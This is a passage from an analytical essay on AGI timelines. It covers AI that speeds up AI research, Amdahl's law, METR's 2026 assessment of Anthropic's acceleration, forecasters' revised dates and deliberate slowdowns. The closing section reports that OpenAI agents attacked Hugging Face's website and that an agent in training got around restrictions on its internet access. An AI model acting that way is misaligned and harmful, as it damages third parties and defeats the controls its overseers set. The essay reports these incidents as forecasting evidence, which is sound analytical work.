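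How far to correct LEAP's date depends on what AGI requires beyond the abilities that benchmarks measure. The experts' median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Suppose they expect AI to take twice as long as it really will to gain the measured abilities. If AGI requires only those abilities, the wait is 12 years and the date is 2038. If those abilities account for the first half of the expected wait, and AI has to gain others afterwards, the first 12 years shrink to six and the date is 2044. If AI develops the other abilities at the same time and they take the full 24 years, the date stays at 2050, however much the experts underestimated progress on benchmarks.

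## Whether AI that does AI research brings the date forward

Forecasters who extrapolate past progress in AI assume that researchers will keep working in much the same way. If AI takes over part of AI research, the past rate of progress no longer predicts the future rate. In 1965, I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine that would speed up progress by designing better machines. But AI can start to speed up research well before it surpasses people, by doing some of a researcher's work.

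Suppose that human-level AI is 20 years away at the old rate of progress, which puts it in 2046. If AI doubles the rate now and the rate then stays constant, the wait falls to ten years. Now suppose that the rate doubles immediately, and doubles again each time researchers complete another five years' worth of progress at the old rate. The wait in years is then

T = ∫₀²⁰ dx / (2 × 2^(x/5)) ≈ 3.4

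where x is the progress made so far, measured in years at the old rate. Human-level AI arrives in spring 2030. The three dates start from the same distance and the same past trend, and differ only in what AI does to the pace of research.

### The work that remains

An AI researcher thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, waits while computers run the experiment, and decides what to try next. If AI speeds up only some of these steps, the others soon take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

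| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Making AI faster at the research tasks it already does soon stops speeding up research as a whole. Automating more of the tasks helps much more, so a forecaster needs to know which ones will be automated last. Experiments are an obvious candidate. An AI system may write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run can still occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

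The formula is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Researchers with plenty of cheap labour could plan their experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that allows for this:

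rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, and C is the computing power available for research. With ten times the labour and the same computing power, progress is about 3.5 times faster, and with ten times as much of both, it is ten times faster. The exponents are assumptions, but the model reflects the idea that labour and computing power can each partly make up for a shortage of the other.

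### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Faster progress brings the date forward even if the pace never increases again. For an *intelligence explosion*, each improvement in AI must also speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If labour is all that research needs, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

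- If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it reaches some physical limit.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Research also needs computers. If the supply of chips is fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate by itself. Nobody knows what r is for the most advanced AI systems, so people who agree that AI has doubled the speed of research can still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

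### METR's study of Anthropic

Until recently, most of the evidence on this question came from AI companies' own statements. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how it develops its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on the test scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

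The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

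The result also depends on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its later progress look faster. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so METR could also have underestimated the change.

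Some of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Anyone extrapolating only from released models may therefore notice a change in pace several months late.

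The two versions of the index also measure different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find a clear explanation of how they differ, but guessed that Anthropic's contains more programming and more long tasks that a model does on its own. Progress at the top end of Epoch's version depends more on mathematics. Programming matters more than mathematics for speeding up AI research, so Anthropic's version may be the better one to watch. But it is also likely to reflect a company's own strengths more than Epoch's does.

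METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed about what the evidence meant, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on their judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

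METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis too. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

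### What the companies have reported

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

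The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unimportant for predicting a date, but 2 was significant for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has reasons to understate its speed as well as to exaggerate it, and METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

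*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives a much larger figure. It reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, argued that researchers must be more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is hard to verify, because AI makes long programs easy to produce.

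In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the measured pace of progress, because in Greenblatt's model, 12 times as much research labour would make software progress 3.9 times faster even with no extra computers.

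Estimates from outside the company are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew from earlier research that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

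Controlled experiments should settle the question, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) had software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. For newly recruited developers, AI reduced the time a task took by an estimated 4%, with a confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some of the developers and tasks that gained most from AI never entered the experiment.

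| Source | What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer experiment | Time per task for new recruits, late 2025 | 4% less |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering at two companies, early 2026 | 1.6 times |
| METR's survey | Value of respondents' own work, March 2026 | 2 times |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 times |
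| METR's study of Anthropic | Pace of progress on Anthropic's index, October 2026 | 1.9 times |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. An engineer can write eight times as much code while the company progresses only twice as fast, because of Amdahl's law. The last row matters most for a forecast because it describes progress itself, while the other rows describe work that may not lead to progress.

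Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by making contributions on its own. OpenAI's records of real research tasks fit this account, since agents still failed most of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an AI system that can do research on its own by March 2028. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

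### Forecasters who moved their dates earlier

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was less surprised and thought events were now several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecast for a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI system that can take over AI research as a whole, to 2027. In April, Kokotajlo had still expected the automated coder, an earlier milestone, in mid-2028. Lifland also moved his median earlier, from about 2030. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her 2020 model, also expects very rapid progress soon.

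An earlier argument of Greenblatt's helps explain why a doubled pace could justify such a large revision. In the spring, Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speed-up of labour was very unlikely, but that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed in one. In his model, four times the labour makes software progress 2.1 times faster. METR has now estimated that overall progress has sped up by roughly that much. If AI's help to researchers is the main cause, something close to the labour speed-up he doubted has happened.

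Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's estimates of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that trend continued, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, and the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

This is a short series to extrapolate, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve through the same two points, it passes 90% in early 2027 but never quite reaches 100%. Even a share of 90% would leave the tenth of the work that is hardest for AI, and Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of ten.

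### The case for a slower course

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano draw attention to spending and the other inputs to research. A company that buys more computers, hires more people and pays for better data will progress faster whether or not AI helps. Epoch AI linked the speed-up of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which also could have been developed without AI doing the research.

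METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, since otherwise they would run out of ways to test their ideas. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half.

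An example shows why the attribution is so uncertain. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing training compute and half from better software. If only the software half speeds up, it has to become three times faster for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). In Greenblatt's model there are several ways to get there:

- With no extra computing power for research, labour has to increase 7.4-fold, because 7.4^0.55 is about 3.
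- If computing power for research triples, labour only has to triple as well.

The second way looks more plausible, but it doesn't give a single correct figure for how much of the gain AI caused. Tripling both labour and computing power would raise the rate of software progress from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Tripling labour alone would raise it to 1.8, which is 0.8 of that gain, or about 40%. But if computing power were tripled first, the rate would rise to 1.6, and tripling labour afterwards would add the remaining 1.4, or about 70% of the gain. Part of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli could therefore be about how to divide a joint effect.

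Their disagreement still matters for the date. If AI labour alone produced the doubling, it can continue as long as the models improve. If it also took a matching increase in computing power, the next doubling will too. Companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on computers for many years, so the acceleration, though real, would last only while that spending kept growing.

The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's figure of 1.9, because AI can make research much faster at a given level of spending without improving itself quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating if spending stopped growing. In the earlier model, r may be too low, or AI may do too little of the research for r to matter yet. But their conclusion is about the present, and the feedback grows stronger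 as AI does more of the research.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett argued that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, so AI that could do all of it could also do most other jobs. If so, AI research is unlikely to be fully automated long before the rest of the economy.

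Kokotajlo's view depends on AI research being unusually easy to automate. Most of it happens on computers, experiments often produce a score, and the companies that would benefit have the data and the motive to automate it. The low success rates in OpenAI's records support Erdil's view, as do Naam's estimates of the length of real tasks that AI can reliably complete. But METR's finding that the pace has already doubled is evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because hardly anyone who expected slow progress had predicted it.

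Erdil's one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is high for an event of that size, and his date of 2040 is ten years earlier than the one LEAP's median expert gave for AGI. His forecast for 2029 can be tested soon. Suppose someone thinks Erdil's 20% and a rival forecast of 80% are equally likely to be the better forecast. If no intelligence explosion has happened by the start of 2029, they should raise the probability that Erdil's is better from 50% to 80%, and if one has happened, they should lower it to 20%.

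Before then, a levelling-off in companies' spending on computers would provide a better test. If the pace of progress keeps rising, AI is probably driving it. If the pace falls back when spending does, Imas and Garicano were right to emphasise the other inputs. Outsiders will be able to tell which is happening only if companies publish the kind of data that Anthropic removed from METR's report, or let more evaluators see it.

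### Deliberate slowdowns

Most of these dates assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose, which stopped being a safe assumption in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

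Shelving a release delays public access to a system that already exists. Pausing training delays the next system, though usually by less than the length of the pause, because researchers can keep developing methods in the meantime.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the whole AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware, his company, Anthropic, had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. METR estimates that in October, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace.

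An effective agreement could delay human-level AI by years. In the example at the start of this section, human-level AI was 20 years away at the old rate, but a growing speed-up from AI cut the wait to 3.4 years. Suppose governments instead hold progress to the old rate for five years and then lift the limit. Researchers would make five years' worth of progress under the agreement and need another 1.6 years for the rest, so the wait would be 6.6 years, nearly twice as long. If Tadepalli is right about what research needs, governments could impose such a limit by restricting the computing power companies use for research, which is easier to observe than their use of AI.

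The chance of a slowdown depends on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster can't subtract a fixed probability for it. The pauses of 2026 followed incidents that less capable systems could not have caused. The faster AI research accelerates, the more reason companies or governments have to intervene, and the less time they have to agree on how. But competition also gives them more reason to continue, because a company or country that believes human-level AI is two years away has more to lose by stopping than one that believes it is twenty years away.
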